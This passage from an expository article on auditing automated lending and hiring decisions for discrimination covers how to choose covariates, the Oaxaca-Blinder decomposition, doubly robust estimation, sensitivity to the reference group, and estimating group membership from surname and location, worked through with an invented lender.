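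Most variables are harder to classify than a voice or an irrelevant diploma. Postcode stands in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but it may also carry information about risk. Ayres suggested keeping such a variable in the regression and capping its coefficient at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues replied that analysts would struggle to determine and defend the cap.

Calling a variable "merit" does not justify counting it as an explanation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a tool that neutralises explicit proxies for protected traits and flags the decisions that change. On Adult, a standard set of US census records, correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449. The paper attributes the remaining disparity to education and hours worked, which it had labelled as merit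 although both correlate with sex and race. It calls this a property of the world and the data, not a defect of the audit. This is only partly right, because the labels were a choice and different ones would have changed how much disparity remained.

### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues propose a method that avoids sorting variables when a decision has a clear, measurable goal. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk of the relevant outcome, such as default, and then compares how often each group gets each decision at the same estimated risk. Postcode then counts as an explanation only to the extent that it predicts default. Even group membership goes into the risk estimate, because leaving it out can distort the estimate. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula without gender overstates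 their risk. Finally, the analyst checks how much unrecorded information could change the result, which a later section covers.

They tried this on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers are allowed to frisk someone they believe to be armed, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding a weapon. Police frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The table gives each group's odds of being frisked relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

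| Comparison | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything removed most of the disparity, while controlling only for risk made it larger than the raw figure. The officers' forms recorded details such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but hardly predicted weapons. An estimated 2.7 percent of the white people whom officers stopped carried a weapon, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people.

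Jung and colleagues used a simulation to show that the two regressions measure different things. They generated artificial stops in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race once the other variables were known. The regression with all the controls correctly found almost no difference in treatment. But at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians, because the simulated officers responded to factors that had little to do with weapons.

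The method requires an agreed goal for the decisions. If finding a weapon near a school matters more than finding one elsewhere, the chance of finding a weapon isn't the right measure of risk, and adding school zones as a control can reintroduce included-variable bias. The average gap can also hide differences between risk levels. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true among high-risk people, so which group fared worse overall depends on how the analyst weights the levels of risk.

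An auditor of a model has to estimate risk from actual repayments. If the auditor used the lender's own score instead, a group-blind lender with a fixed cut-off would pass automatically, because it gives everyone with the same score the same decision.

### Allowable for what?

For many outcomes, no single goal can replace the whole list of covariates. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, therefore asks two questions about each variable. The first is whether the gap in outcomes should be measured among people who are equal on that variable. If so, the variable is *outcome-allowable*. The second is whether an intervention to equalise a factor, which Jackson calls the target, may treat people differently because of the variable. If so, the variable is *target-allowable*.

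His example is high blood pressure, which is under control less often in Black patients than in white patients. A health system wants to know how much this gap would shrink if doctors stepped up treatment equally readily for both groups, so treatment is the target. Age and sex are outcome-allowable in his preferred version. Blood pressure at the first visit and diabetes are only target-allowable. Doctors should take them into account, but a health system can respond to them, so they do not justify a worse result. Education and private insurance are neither, since doctors should not base treatment on schooling. The analyst still adjusts for education and insurance as confounders but does not equalise them.

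He considers several things when sorting variables. One is whether society can change a characteristic, or at least its effects. Another is what he calls the social contract, the criteria people accept for handing out a particular good. He also considers how the figure will be used. If a regulator ranked clinics by their racial gaps without adjusting for how sick their patients were, clinics might start to avoid complicated patients.

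These considerations can conflict, and which matters more may depend on the data. Black patients in his example are younger on average, and older patients have worse control. Leaving age out would therefore hide some of the unjust difference, whereas the usual worry is that adjusting will hide it.

Software makes these choices whether or not the analyst does. Jackson works out what several standard methods assume when an analyst uses them to study one target:

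| Method | Outcome gap measured at equal | Treatment may depend on | Adjusted for only as confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oaxaca-Blinder, linear regression | nothing | nothing | all covariates |
| Oaxaca-Blinder, reweighting | nothing | all covariates | none |
| Standard mediation estimators | all covariates | all covariates | none |
| Jackson's proposal | age, sex | age, sex, blood pressure, diabetes | education, insurance |

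Few health systems would want to carry out the intervention that either version describes. The linear version gives Black patients the same overall rate of extra treatment as white patients, however high their blood pressure is, and the reweighted version lets treatment still depend on education and insurance.

For a lending model, the nearest equivalent is an audit of one input. Suppose the auditor asks how much of the gap is associated with requested loan size. By default, the linear decomposition equalises average loan size between the groups regardless of income. A lender would want to equalise it among people with the same income, which the analyst has to specify.

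### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren and colleagues use the decomposition to study the discrimination that lies behind the covariates. The researcher must first choose a *reference qualification*, $q$, which defines who counts as equally qualified. Total discrimination is the gap among people with the same $q$. In the notation for a rule $f(x,g)$ that may read group, it splits into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A\big[f(X,A) - f(X,B)\mid q\big]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A\big[f(X,B)\mid q\big] - \mathbb{E}_B\big[f(X,B)\mid q\big]}_{\text{systemic}}.$$

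The direct part is the effect of the group label on the decision about someone whose other inputs stay the same. The systemic part comes from equally qualified people having different inputs, for instance because an earlier employer turned one of them away. This is an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition among people with the same qualification $q$, with the explained part renamed systemic discrimination. For a group-blind model the direct part is zero, so any gap between equally qualified people is systemic.

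The result then depends on $q$. If $q$ includes all the inputs, systemic discrimination is zero by definition. If $q$ is the same for everyone, total discrimination is the group gap. In a hypothetical about cancer screening, three economists reach different answers because they hold different things equal. The first gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients and finds a slight bias against white patients. The second has patients report identical medical histories to the nurse who writes the file, and finds a slight bias against Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same true cancer status and finds a large bias against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family history.

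The same disagreement appeared with real people in the experiment where predictors saw a distorted signal of workers' performance. Bohren and colleagues told some of the 300 first-round predictors each worker's group, and all 300 knew how the signal was distorted. In a second round, 400 people made their own predictions after seeing only a first-round prediction. The table gives the gap in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between the group whose signal was lowered and the group whose signal was raised.

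| Predictors | Knew workers' group | At equal true performance | At equal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | no | −0.85 | 0.01 |
| First round | yes | −0.46 | +0.66 |
| Second round | no | −0.95 | −0.02 |
| Second round | yes | −1.04 | +0.08 |

In the second row, an auditor who controlled for the signal would report discrimination in favour of the disadvantaged group, when the predictors had in fact corrected for about half of the distortion. People in the second round hardly corrected at all, even when they knew the groups and knew that the first-round predictors had not.

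The December 2023 draft of the paper reports a more realistic experiment with 208 hiring managers. They rated invented résumés for an entry-level job from 1 to 10, and the researchers would use their answers to match them with real applicants. The first set of résumés had distinctively white names, and two in six listed entry-level work. The second set differed only in having distinctively Black names. The third set also had distinctively Black names, but only one résumé in six listed entry-level work. This difference in experience was based on an earlier field study by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which employers called back 34 percent of white applicants and 14 percent of equally qualified Black applicants.

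The third set scored 0.463 points lower than the first, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Changing only the names accounted for 0.075 points of this gap, and the difference in experience accounted for the other 0.388. An ordinary decomposition would therefore have counted over four fifths of the gap as "explained by experience". The numbers are rough, because the 0.075 is not statistically significant and the 0.388 is significant only at the 10 percent level. The managers had read about Pager's findings before they started, which may have made them more careful about names.

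The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2025) reports two field experiments. In one, racial discrimination builds up over rounds of hiring because employers discriminate more against inexperienced workers, who then miss out on experience that later employers reward highly. The other shows that differences in the wording of recommendation letters for men and women can lead to systemic discrimination in scientific and technical hiring.

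Comparing people with the same true performance can miss discrimination that affected their performance. In another experiment from the draft, 100 people chose how many tasks to do for two companies that would both pay them for the work. One company openly paid members of one group less for the same performance, and the other ignored group. People did fewer tasks when they were in the disadvantaged group, so the second company paid them about 12 cents, or 20 percent, less. The second company did not discriminate when measured at equal performance, but at equal cost of effort the whole 12 cents was systemic discrimination, which that company had not caused and could not have seen.

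Researchers have also applied the split to survey data, where they have less control over what each part contains. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) estimates that Black workers in its data earn $3,740 a year less than white workers, and that $2,230 of this gap is direct discrimination. The $2,230 is what remains after adjusting for background characteristics, so any omitted qualification would distort it.

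### Would they have repaid?

The auditor could set aside the lender's inputs and compare people who would in fact repay. Suppose the invented lender's formula gives everyone's true chance of repaying, and the cut-off is 0.6. The lender approves only steady earners outside the low-price postcodes, who make up 62.3 percent of A and 27.5 percent of B, and 70 percent of them repay. Across all applicants, 54 percent of A and 38 percent of B would repay. The share of a group's good payers who get a loan is

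$$\frac{\text{approval rate} \times \text{repayment rate among the approved}}{\text{repayment rate in the whole group}}.$$

A good payer from A has an 81 percent chance of getting a loan, compared with 51 percent for a good payer from B, even though the lender treats applicants with the same risk alike.

The denominator is uncertain because a lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved. If the auditor assumed that the rejected applicants would have repaid at the same 70 percent rate, the two figures would be 62 and 28 percent, and the gap would grow from 30 to 35 points.

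Bohren and colleagues describe how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) solved this problem for bail, where courts observe pretrial misconduct only among defendants a judge released. Courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Comparing judges therefore shows how the misconduct rate changes as release becomes more common, and the analyst can extrapolate to the rate if judges released everyone. An automated lender with a single cut-off does not allow this comparison. The lender would have to approve some applicants below the cut-off at random, which costs money, or to have used different cut-offs for similar applicants in the past.

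Jung and colleagues also criticise conditioning on what people would actually do, because such measures can find discrimination by a decision maker who treats equal risks equally when the groups' risks are distributed differently. The 30-point gap above arises this way. Bohren and colleagues would count it as systemic discrimination, because the lender's inputs make B's good payers look riskier than A's. The two sides disagree about whether a lender is responsible for what it doesn't know. With perfect information, the lender would approve every good payer and the gap would close, so the gap is a good reason to look for better inputs but weak evidence that the lender is misusing those it has.

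### The case for a long list and for a short one

People who favour a long list of covariates want to hold a decision maker responsible only for its own conduct. A lender did not run the schools or set the wages, and if the auditor leaves out anything relevant, its effect will look like the lender's fault. As with Jackson's clinics, blaming an institution for the people it serves can also lead it to avoid them. A regression that controls for everything the decision maker saw is the usual first test for intentional discrimination, although Jung and colleagues note that a court will normally want other evidence.

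Supporters of short lists answer that a long list lets each institution pass on the previous one's discrimination. In the résumé experiment, no manager had to treat Black names much worse for Black applicants to do worse overall. A long list also rewards a decision maker for using irrelevant criteria, since each criterion becomes another control.

The case for the short list is stronger for a model than for human judgement. The long list is useful when nobody knows whether a loan officer reacted to an applicant's race. An auditor who can inspect a group-blind model already knows that it does not use race as an input, so comparing applicants on all its inputs adds little. It is more useful to ask the lender to justify each input. An auditor using a short list does risk treating a sound predictor as unfair. Where repayment data are good enough, the best protection against this is to compare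 people at equal estimated risk.

Predictive power alone may not justify including a variable, though. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, give the example of how often someone changes address, which can help predict default but lacks a clear business purpose and may act as a stand-in for race. Whoever chooses the list should write down the reason for each entry before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to include the variable that closes the gap.

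### What the law accepts

In US law, the doctrine of disparate treatment concerns intent, and disparate impact concerns effects. In a disparate-impact case, as Jung and colleagues set it out, the plaintiff first shows that a policy falls more heavily on a protected group. The defendant must then show a substantial justification based on a legitimate goal. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a workable alternative would do less harm. Choosing allowable covariates belongs to the second step. For the third, the auditor can look for alternatives by changing the rule and rerunning the model.

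For the first step, many audits borrow the four-fifths rule from employment law, which checks whether one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the other's. The invented lender's ratio is 0.38 to 0.54, or 70 percent, and it would rise to 86 percent if the lender stopped using postcode. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, object to using this ratio to measure compliance, because it is not a legal rule for deciding whether discrimination occurred.

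The doctrine rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in employment and on the Fair Housing Act in housing. For credit generally, Sandy and colleagues cite guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that guidance, a neutral policy with an adverse effect was discriminatory unless it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met by less harmful means.

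In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases less priority, and in November the Bureau moved to remove the doctrine from its credit rules. Employers still face private claims, because Congress wrote the standard into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The directives cover both jobs and services offered to the public for race and sex, but only work for age, religion, disability and sexual orientation. A lender that wanted to keep postcode in its formula would have to show more than a correlation with default. If income and payment history predicted default almost as well, postcode would be hard to defend as necessary.

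## Estimating the split and checking that it is stable

Once the auditor has settled the list of covariates, the split takes five steps.

1. Record each applicant's group, covariates and decision, using the version of the model and the cut-off that the lender actually applies.
2. Fit the outcome on the covariates twice, once in group A and once in group B. This gives estimates of $m_A$ and $m_B$.
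3. Average A's fit over the members of B, and B's fit over the members of A. These are the two counterfactual means. Comparing each with the observed group averages gives the explained and unexplained parts.
4. Bootstrap the result. Draw a new sample of the same size from each group, with replacement, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After about a thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how far chance could have moved each part.
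5. Report both reference groups.

### One rule, two slopes

Even when a model is group-blind, the split can depend on which group is the reference. Suppose the invented lender changes its formula so that a low-price postcode counts against steady earners only. The approval probability is now $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2zw$. As before, 70 percent of A and 50 percent of B have a steady income. Whether or not their income is steady, 20 percent of A and 60 percent of B live in low-price postcodes. The lender approves 55.2 percent of A and 44 percent of B, a gap of 11.2 points.

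The auditor compares the groups on income alone. A steady income raises the approval rate by 36 points in A but by only 28 points in B, because the postcode penalty applies to three in five of B's steady earners. With A as the reference group, income explains 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 points of the gap and leaves 4.0 unexplained. With B as the reference, it explains 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points and leaves 5.6 unexplained.

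The lender applies one formula to everybody, and the slopes differ only because the groups live in different places. In a wage study, an analyst might instead take different slopes as a sign that employers reward the two groups differently. The 4.0 points are what B would gain if its applicants had the same mix of postcodes as A's applicants with the same income. The 5.6 points are what A would lose if it had B's mix. A would lose more because more of its members are steady earners, the only people the penalty affects.

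### How precise the parts are

Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, complained that most studies reported the two parts without any standard errors. He also pointed out a gap in the formulas then available. They allowed for chance in the slopes but treated the groups' average covariates as fixed, although a survey samples those too. With one covariate and A as the reference, the variance of the explained part is approximately

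$$(\bar Z_A - \bar Z_B)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_A) + \hat\beta_A^2\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar Z_B)\big].$$

The older formulas left out the second term. With 500 applicants from each group, the lender's explained part of 7.2 points has a standard error of 1.4 points, but the first term alone would give 0.9. The bootstrap accounts for both sources of error if the auditor redraws the applicants and not just their decisions. If some applications are related, such as several from one household, the auditor should redraw whole households.

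The estimate of the unexplained part is much less precise. Its standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95 percent interval around 4.0 runs from about −2 to 10, and an audit of a thousand files could not rule out an unexplained part of zero. Most of that noise arises because this lender uses a lottery to turn the model's probabilities into approvals. If the auditor records the approval probability instead of the lottery's result, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Most lenders use a cut-off rather than a lottery, but the probability is worth logging whenever the model outputs one.

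### Linear, logistic and machine-learning fits

With income as the only covariate, the fit consists of four averages, one for each combination of group and income level, and every reasonable method gives the same four. The choice of method matters when there are many covariates or when some, such as credit score, take many values.

A linear model is the simplest to fit and the easiest to decompose, but it can predict approval rates below 0 or above 100 percent. Logistic regression keeps predictions within those bounds by fitting an S-shaped curve. Because of the curve, the average prediction differs from the prediction for a person with average covariates, so the auditor has to predict for each applicant and then average the results. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for nonlinear regression models* (Sinning, Hahn and Bauer, 2008) derives a general version of the decomposition for yes-or-no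 and other limited outcomes, with bootstrapped standard errors.

Machine-learning methods such as boosted trees can pick up thresholds and interactions that the auditor didn't think to specify. They do this by allowing some bias to reduce noise, which gives good individual predictions but can distort an average of thousands of them. Their average prediction may not even match the average outcome of the group they were fitted to. The auditor should therefore use the observed group averages wherever the formula allows, and the fitted model only for the counterfactual mean.

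An auditor can also split statistics other than the mean, such as the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1. Jann (2024), in *The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in Stata*, compared private and public employees in Germany. Average log wages were 0.134 lower in the private sector, and differences in schooling and experience accounted for 0.126 of that. Private wages were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.278 against 0.221 in the public sector, and the same characteristics explained none of this difference.

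### Reweighting and the doubly robust estimator

The auditor can also find the counterfactual mean without modelling the outcome, by reweighting A's members so that their covariates match B's. Steady earners make up 70 percent of A and 50 percent of B, so each steady earner in A gets a weight of 50/70 and everyone else in A gets a weight of 50/30. The reweighted approval rate in A is 48 percent, the same figure that A's fit gives when averaged over B.

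With many covariates, the auditor needs a model for the weights. Let $p(z)$, the propensity score, be the probability that a person with covariates $z$ belongs to A rather than B. The weight for each member of A is proportional to $(1-p(z))/p(z)$. Reweighting therefore relies on a good model of group membership, rather than the good model of decisions that regression needs.

Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, set out an estimator that uses both. With A as the reference group, the counterfactual mean is

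$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} \hat m_A(z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in A} \frac{1-\hat p(z_i)}{\hat p(z_i)}\,\big[y_i - \hat m_A(z_i)\big],$$

where $n_B$ is the number of people in B and $y_i$ is each person's outcome. The left-hand sum is the ordinary regression answer. The right-hand sum takes the regression's errors among A's members, weights those members to resemble B, and adds the result as a correction.

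If the regression is right, its errors average zero at every $z$, so the correction is close to zero even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the correction measures the regression's average error for people like those in B and removes it. Suppose an auditor fits a model to A that ignores income and predicts 55.2 percent for everyone, which is 7.2 points too high on average for B. A's steady earners do 10.8 points better than predicted and the others do 25.2 points worse, so with weights of one half each the correction is 5.4 − 12.6 = −7.2 points, which brings the estimate back to 48 percent.

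Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust*. The property matters most when neither model is exactly right, which is usually the case. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two models' errors, so it is small when both are modest. An auditor can therefore use machine-learning models that are slightly biased and converge slowly, and still get a valid confidence interval. If both models are badly wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, with no sign of it in the output.

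Flachaire and Picard add two precautions. The auditor should split the data, fit both models on one part and compute the estimate on the other, then swap the parts and average the two estimates. Otherwise, a flexible model's errors will look too small for people whose outcomes were used to fit it. The auditor should also check that the group model is calibrated. For example, about 70 percent of the applicants given a 70 percent chance of belonging to A should belong to A. Machine-learning classifiers are often poorly calibrated without further adjustment.

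### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

Changing the reference group changed the size of the lender's unexplained part but not its sign. Quintero and colleagues looked for cases where the sign changes too. They compared deaths in hospital between men and women among 3,429 intensive-care patients, using age, type of unit and four measurements at admission as covariates. They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients with five kinds of fit, including TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables. The table shows how many subsets had an explained or unexplained part that changed sign with the reference group.

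| Fit | Subsets with a reversal | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

There are reasons to discount these counts somewhat. A hundred of the 139 subsets are random samples of the same patients, so they overlap heavily. Quintero and colleagues also used a lenient test, counting a reversal as significant if just one of the two estimates differed significantly from zero. With 139 attempts, the two linear cases could easily be chance. They also put the flexible fits directly into the formula, without the correction term of a doubly robust estimator, so some of the extra reversals may come from bias in the fits.

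Their check on US census data is more convincing because it covers 871,849 full-time workers, which reduces noise. They compared workers by race, sex and place of birth within single states and industries. With linear regression, they found reversals in 60 of 183 comparisons for health insurance coverage, 33 of them significant at 5 percent, and in 35 of 217 comparisons for log income, 11 of them significant.

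In one hospital subset of 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The covariates explain 2.1 of those points when women are the reference group, which suggests that the men arrived in worse condition, but −0.7 points when men are the reference group, which suggests that they arrived in slightly better condition. Only the 2.1-point estimate differs significantly from zero.

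Quintero and colleagues illustrate the reversal with heart rate. A higher rate goes with more deaths among the women and fewer among the men. By their coefficients, though, age contributes more to the reversal. The men were 3.9 years older on average, and each year of age adds 0.39 points to the death rate in the women's linear fit but nothing in the men's. This accounts for 1.5 of the 2.1 points. It is hard to believe that age has no effect on men's survival in intensive care, so the linear fit for men is suspect. Boosted trees and TabPFN gave a positive explained part with either reference group in this subset.

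The unexplained part can change sign with the choice of reference group even when there is no noise or bad fit. Quintero and colleagues construct an example in which blood pressure depends on body mass index (BMI). Clinic H's patients have an average BMI of 25 and follow the line 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. Clinic K's average 27 and follow 100 + 1.4 × BMI. The lines cross at a BMI of 26, between the two averages. H's line is 0.4 units below K's at K's average and 0.4 above it at H's average, so the unexplained part is −0.4 with H as the reference and +0.4 with K. With a single covariate, the unexplained part changes sign only when the lines cross between the groups' averages, which an auditor can see on a plot.

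They also prove that switching the reference group changes the sign of the explained part in exactly half of all possible linear models. The proof rescales the covariates so that the groups differ by one unit on each. It then gives equal weight to every combination of positive and negative slopes within fixed limits, and lets the slopes in one group vary independently of those in the other. Under these assumptions, the explained part is equally likely to be positive or negative for each reference group, and the two signs are independent, so they differ half the time.

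Real slopes are rarely so unrelated, since a condition that raises men's risk of death usually raises women's as well. Quintero and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may be why the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets with linear regression. The theorem shows that reversals are not exceptional, but it doesn't estimate how often an auditor will find one.

### Pooled and averaged references

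Several economists have tried to avoid the choice with a reference that belongs to neither group. Jann reviews the main proposals. Reimers averaged the two groups' slopes, Cotton weighted them by group size, and Neumark fitted one regression to both groups together. The table applies some of these to the lender's 11.2-point gap, with groups of equal size.

| Reference | Explained by income | Unexplained |
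|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Group B | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Average of the two slopes | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Both groups pooled | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Pooled, with a group indicator | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The case for a shared reference starts from what would happen if the disparity ended. Using men's pay as the reference assumes that employers pay men correctly and underpay women, while using women's pay assumes that they overpay men. Neumark argued that employers may underpay women and overpay men, in which case the fair wage lies between the two. Flachaire and Picard describe the pooled reference as an equal division of what people with the same covariates already receive. This is a sensible benchmark for a lender with a fixed amount to lend, because the lender would approve as many people at each income level as it does now, but at the same rate in both groups.

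Quintero and colleagues reply that there are many ways to pool and no general reason to prefer one, so pooling still requires an arbitrary choice. They also object to averaging, because the average alone doesn't show how far apart the estimates are. An average explained part of 1 point may come from two estimates of 1 point, or from estimates of 21 and −19.

Pooling without a group indicator has a worse fault, which Jann demonstrates with education and pay. If men are better educated and employers also underpay women at every level of education, the pooled regression credits education with some of the men's extra pay. Part of the unexplained gap then moves into the explained part. When the gap at equal covariates is the same size, $\delta$, everywhere, a pooled reference leaves only

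$$\delta\,(1 - R^2)$$

unexplained, where $R^2$ is again the share of the variance in group membership that the covariates account for.

Under the lender's original formula, $\delta$ was 6.8 points and income predicts group only weakly, so the pooled regression leaves 6.5 points unexplained. If the auditor added covariates that have no influence on decisions but raise the $R^2$ for predicting group to 0.9, the unexplained part would fall to 0.7 points. The lender would then look almost blameless because the auditor had found good predictors of group. Flachaire and Picard favour the pooled reference but warn that it is sensitive to irrelevant variables. Including a group indicator in the pooled regression, as Jann proposes, restores the 6.8 points in this example.

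*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends another option, the three-part version, which reports the interaction separately. The interaction arises only when both incomes and slopes differ between the groups, so it makes no sense to credit all of it to either one. For the lender, the three parts are 5.6 points for income, 4.0 for the difference in slopes and 1.6 for the interaction. The interaction is also the difference between the explained parts under the two reference groups, 7.2 − 5.6, so readers can calculate it from any report that gives both. That is a good reason to publish the two splits and to add a pooled figure, if at all, only beside them.

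### Overlap

To estimate the counterfactual mean with A as the reference, the auditor needs to know how A's members fare at every covariate value found in B. This is difficult where A has few members. With reweighting, for example, if only one applicant in a hundred at some value of $z$ belongs to A, that person stands in for 99 members of B, and one unusual decision can shift the result. If nobody at that value belongs to A, the weight is undefined.

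The problem is common. Flachaire and Picard cite a study by Strittmatter and Wunsch of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. In the private sector, 55 percent of women had no comparable man on the ten variables that mattered most for men's pay.

A linear regression gives an answer even where a group has no data, because it extrapolates. Suppose everyone in A has a diploma but only some of B do. The analyst cannot estimate the effect of a diploma from A's data and so has to drop that variable from A's regression. The regression then predicts outcomes for B's members without diplomas as if they had them, with no warning in the output.

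The alternative is trimming, which means removing people who have no close counterpart in the reference group, as the French job-recommender audit did. Flachaire and Picard show that trimming amounts to assuming no unexplained gap among the people removed. Results can also depend heavily on how rare a counterpart must be before the analyst removes someone. Their pooled reference avoids this choice because it compares everyone with the average for people like them and never divides by a small probability. But if a profile contains only women, that average is the women's own, so their estimated disparity is zero by construction, and no estimator can supply the missing comparison with men.

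An auditor who can run the decision rule needs overlap only for the inputs left out of the covariates, so it matters less if a group has no members at some covariate values. Suppose everyone in A had a steady income. Under the formula $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2zw$, the auditor could still calculate A's average approval rate without a steady income, because the chance of approval would be 30 percent in any postcode. Under the original formula, the chance is 30 percent outside the low-price postcodes and 10 percent inside them, so the average could be anywhere between 10 and 30 percent, depending on where such people would live.

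Half of B has no steady income, so the counterfactual mean would be uncertain by half of those 20 points, or 10 points. Without access to the rule, the only certain limits would be 0 and 100 percent, so the uncertainty would be 50 points.

### Contributions of single variables

A lender that learns half of its gap is explained will want to know which variables explain it. A linear decomposition has a separate term for each covariate, so the auditor can read off each one's share without making further choices. If one variable changes the effect of another in the model, their shares depend on the order in which the auditor equalises them.

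If the auditor now uses both income and postcode as covariates, the explained part is the whole 11.2 points. If B is given A's incomes and then A's postcodes, each step raises its approval rate by 5.6 points. If the postcodes change first, they add only 4.0 points, because B still has fewer steady earners who can benefit, and the incomes then add 7.2. Switching the reference group gave the same two pairs of numbers, because the choice of reference group also determines which change comes first.

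Shapley averaging takes the mean of each variable's contribution over all possible orders, which here gives 6.4 points for income and 4.8 for postcode. *Digital Divide* (2023), an analysis of Canadian internet use, applies this method to gaps between groups defined by age and education. It fits logistic regressions, sorts the covariates into four blocks, and switches each block from the values of the reference group (people aged 65 and over with at most a high school education) to those of the group under study. Four blocks have 24 possible orders. The average contributions add up exactly to the explained part, which makes the method attractive for a report. But like averaged reference groups, they can hide the fact that a variable widens the gap in one order and narrows it in another. They can also change if the analyst draws the blocks differently.

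Dividing the unexplained part is much riskier, because the result can depend on how the analyst codes a variable. In the wage example, with A as the reference, the unexplained 2.50 dollars consisted of 1 dollar from B's lower starting wage (the intercept) and 1.50 dollars from its lower reward for experience. If the analyst counted experience from the fifth year instead of from zero, the same data would put 2.25 dollars in the intercept and 25 cents in the reward for experience. Jann concludes that such a division is meaningful only for variables with a natural zero, which credit scores, unlike years of experience, don't have.

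Categorical inputs have the same problem. A regression represents a category such as steady income with a 0-or-1 variable and measures its effect relative to the category the analyst leaves out. With A as the reference group and "not steady" left out, income accounts for all 4.0 points of the lender's unexplained part. If "steady" is left out instead, income accounts for −4.0 points and the intercept for 8.0. A common fix is to measure each category against the average of all categories. The choice of omitted category then no longer matters, but here this gives a third split, with zero for income and 4.0 for the intercept.

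The explained part does not depend on how a variable is coded, as long as the auditor adds up all the variable's categories. For the unexplained part, it is better to report the gap at each level of the covariate. Among steady earners, the lender's approval rate is 8 points higher for A's applicants than for B's, and among the rest there is no gap. The lender can use these two results to decide where to look, and they don't depend on coding.

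### When group membership is itself a guess

These estimates assume that the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. American mortgage lenders record race, but credit card and car loan companies are generally not allowed to require applicants to state theirs (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Auditors and regulators therefore estimate race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is within each race with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The US consumer finance regulator used it in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a large car lender, and critics complained that the method exaggerated disparities.

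Chen and colleagues give an example of this in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70 percent of the rich neighbourhood and 30 percent of the poor one, so the true gap in approvals is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B, and so reports a gap of 100 points.

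They propose keeping the probabilities and using them as weights, so that each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the correct 40 points because approval in the example is unrelated to race among people in the same neighbourhood. When that condition fails, the weighted estimate is wrong too. For example, if a lender favours A over B within neighbourhoods, the weights blend the two groups' outcomes and understate the gap. On real mortgage data with location as the only clue to race, assigning labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off. The weighted estimate tended to be too low.

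Inferring group membership can distort a decomposition more than it distorts the gap. Suppose the auditor of the invented lender, whose formula is $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2zw$, has to infer group from postcode. A resident of a low-price postcode has a 25 percent chance of belonging to A, and anyone else has a 67 percent chance. The table uses income as the covariate and A as the reference group.

| Group labels | Gap | Explained by income | Unexplained |
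|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 11.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Likelier group for the postcode | 14.3 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Probabilities as weights | 5.7 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Assigning everyone in a postcode to the more likely group means comparing postcodes instead of groups, so the postcode penalty nearly triples the estimated unexplained part. Using the weights gives nearly the right unexplained part but misses most of the explained part, because it assumes that members of A and B in the same postcode are equally likely to have a steady income. Adding surnames would improve the guesses and reduce the errors, but not eliminate them.

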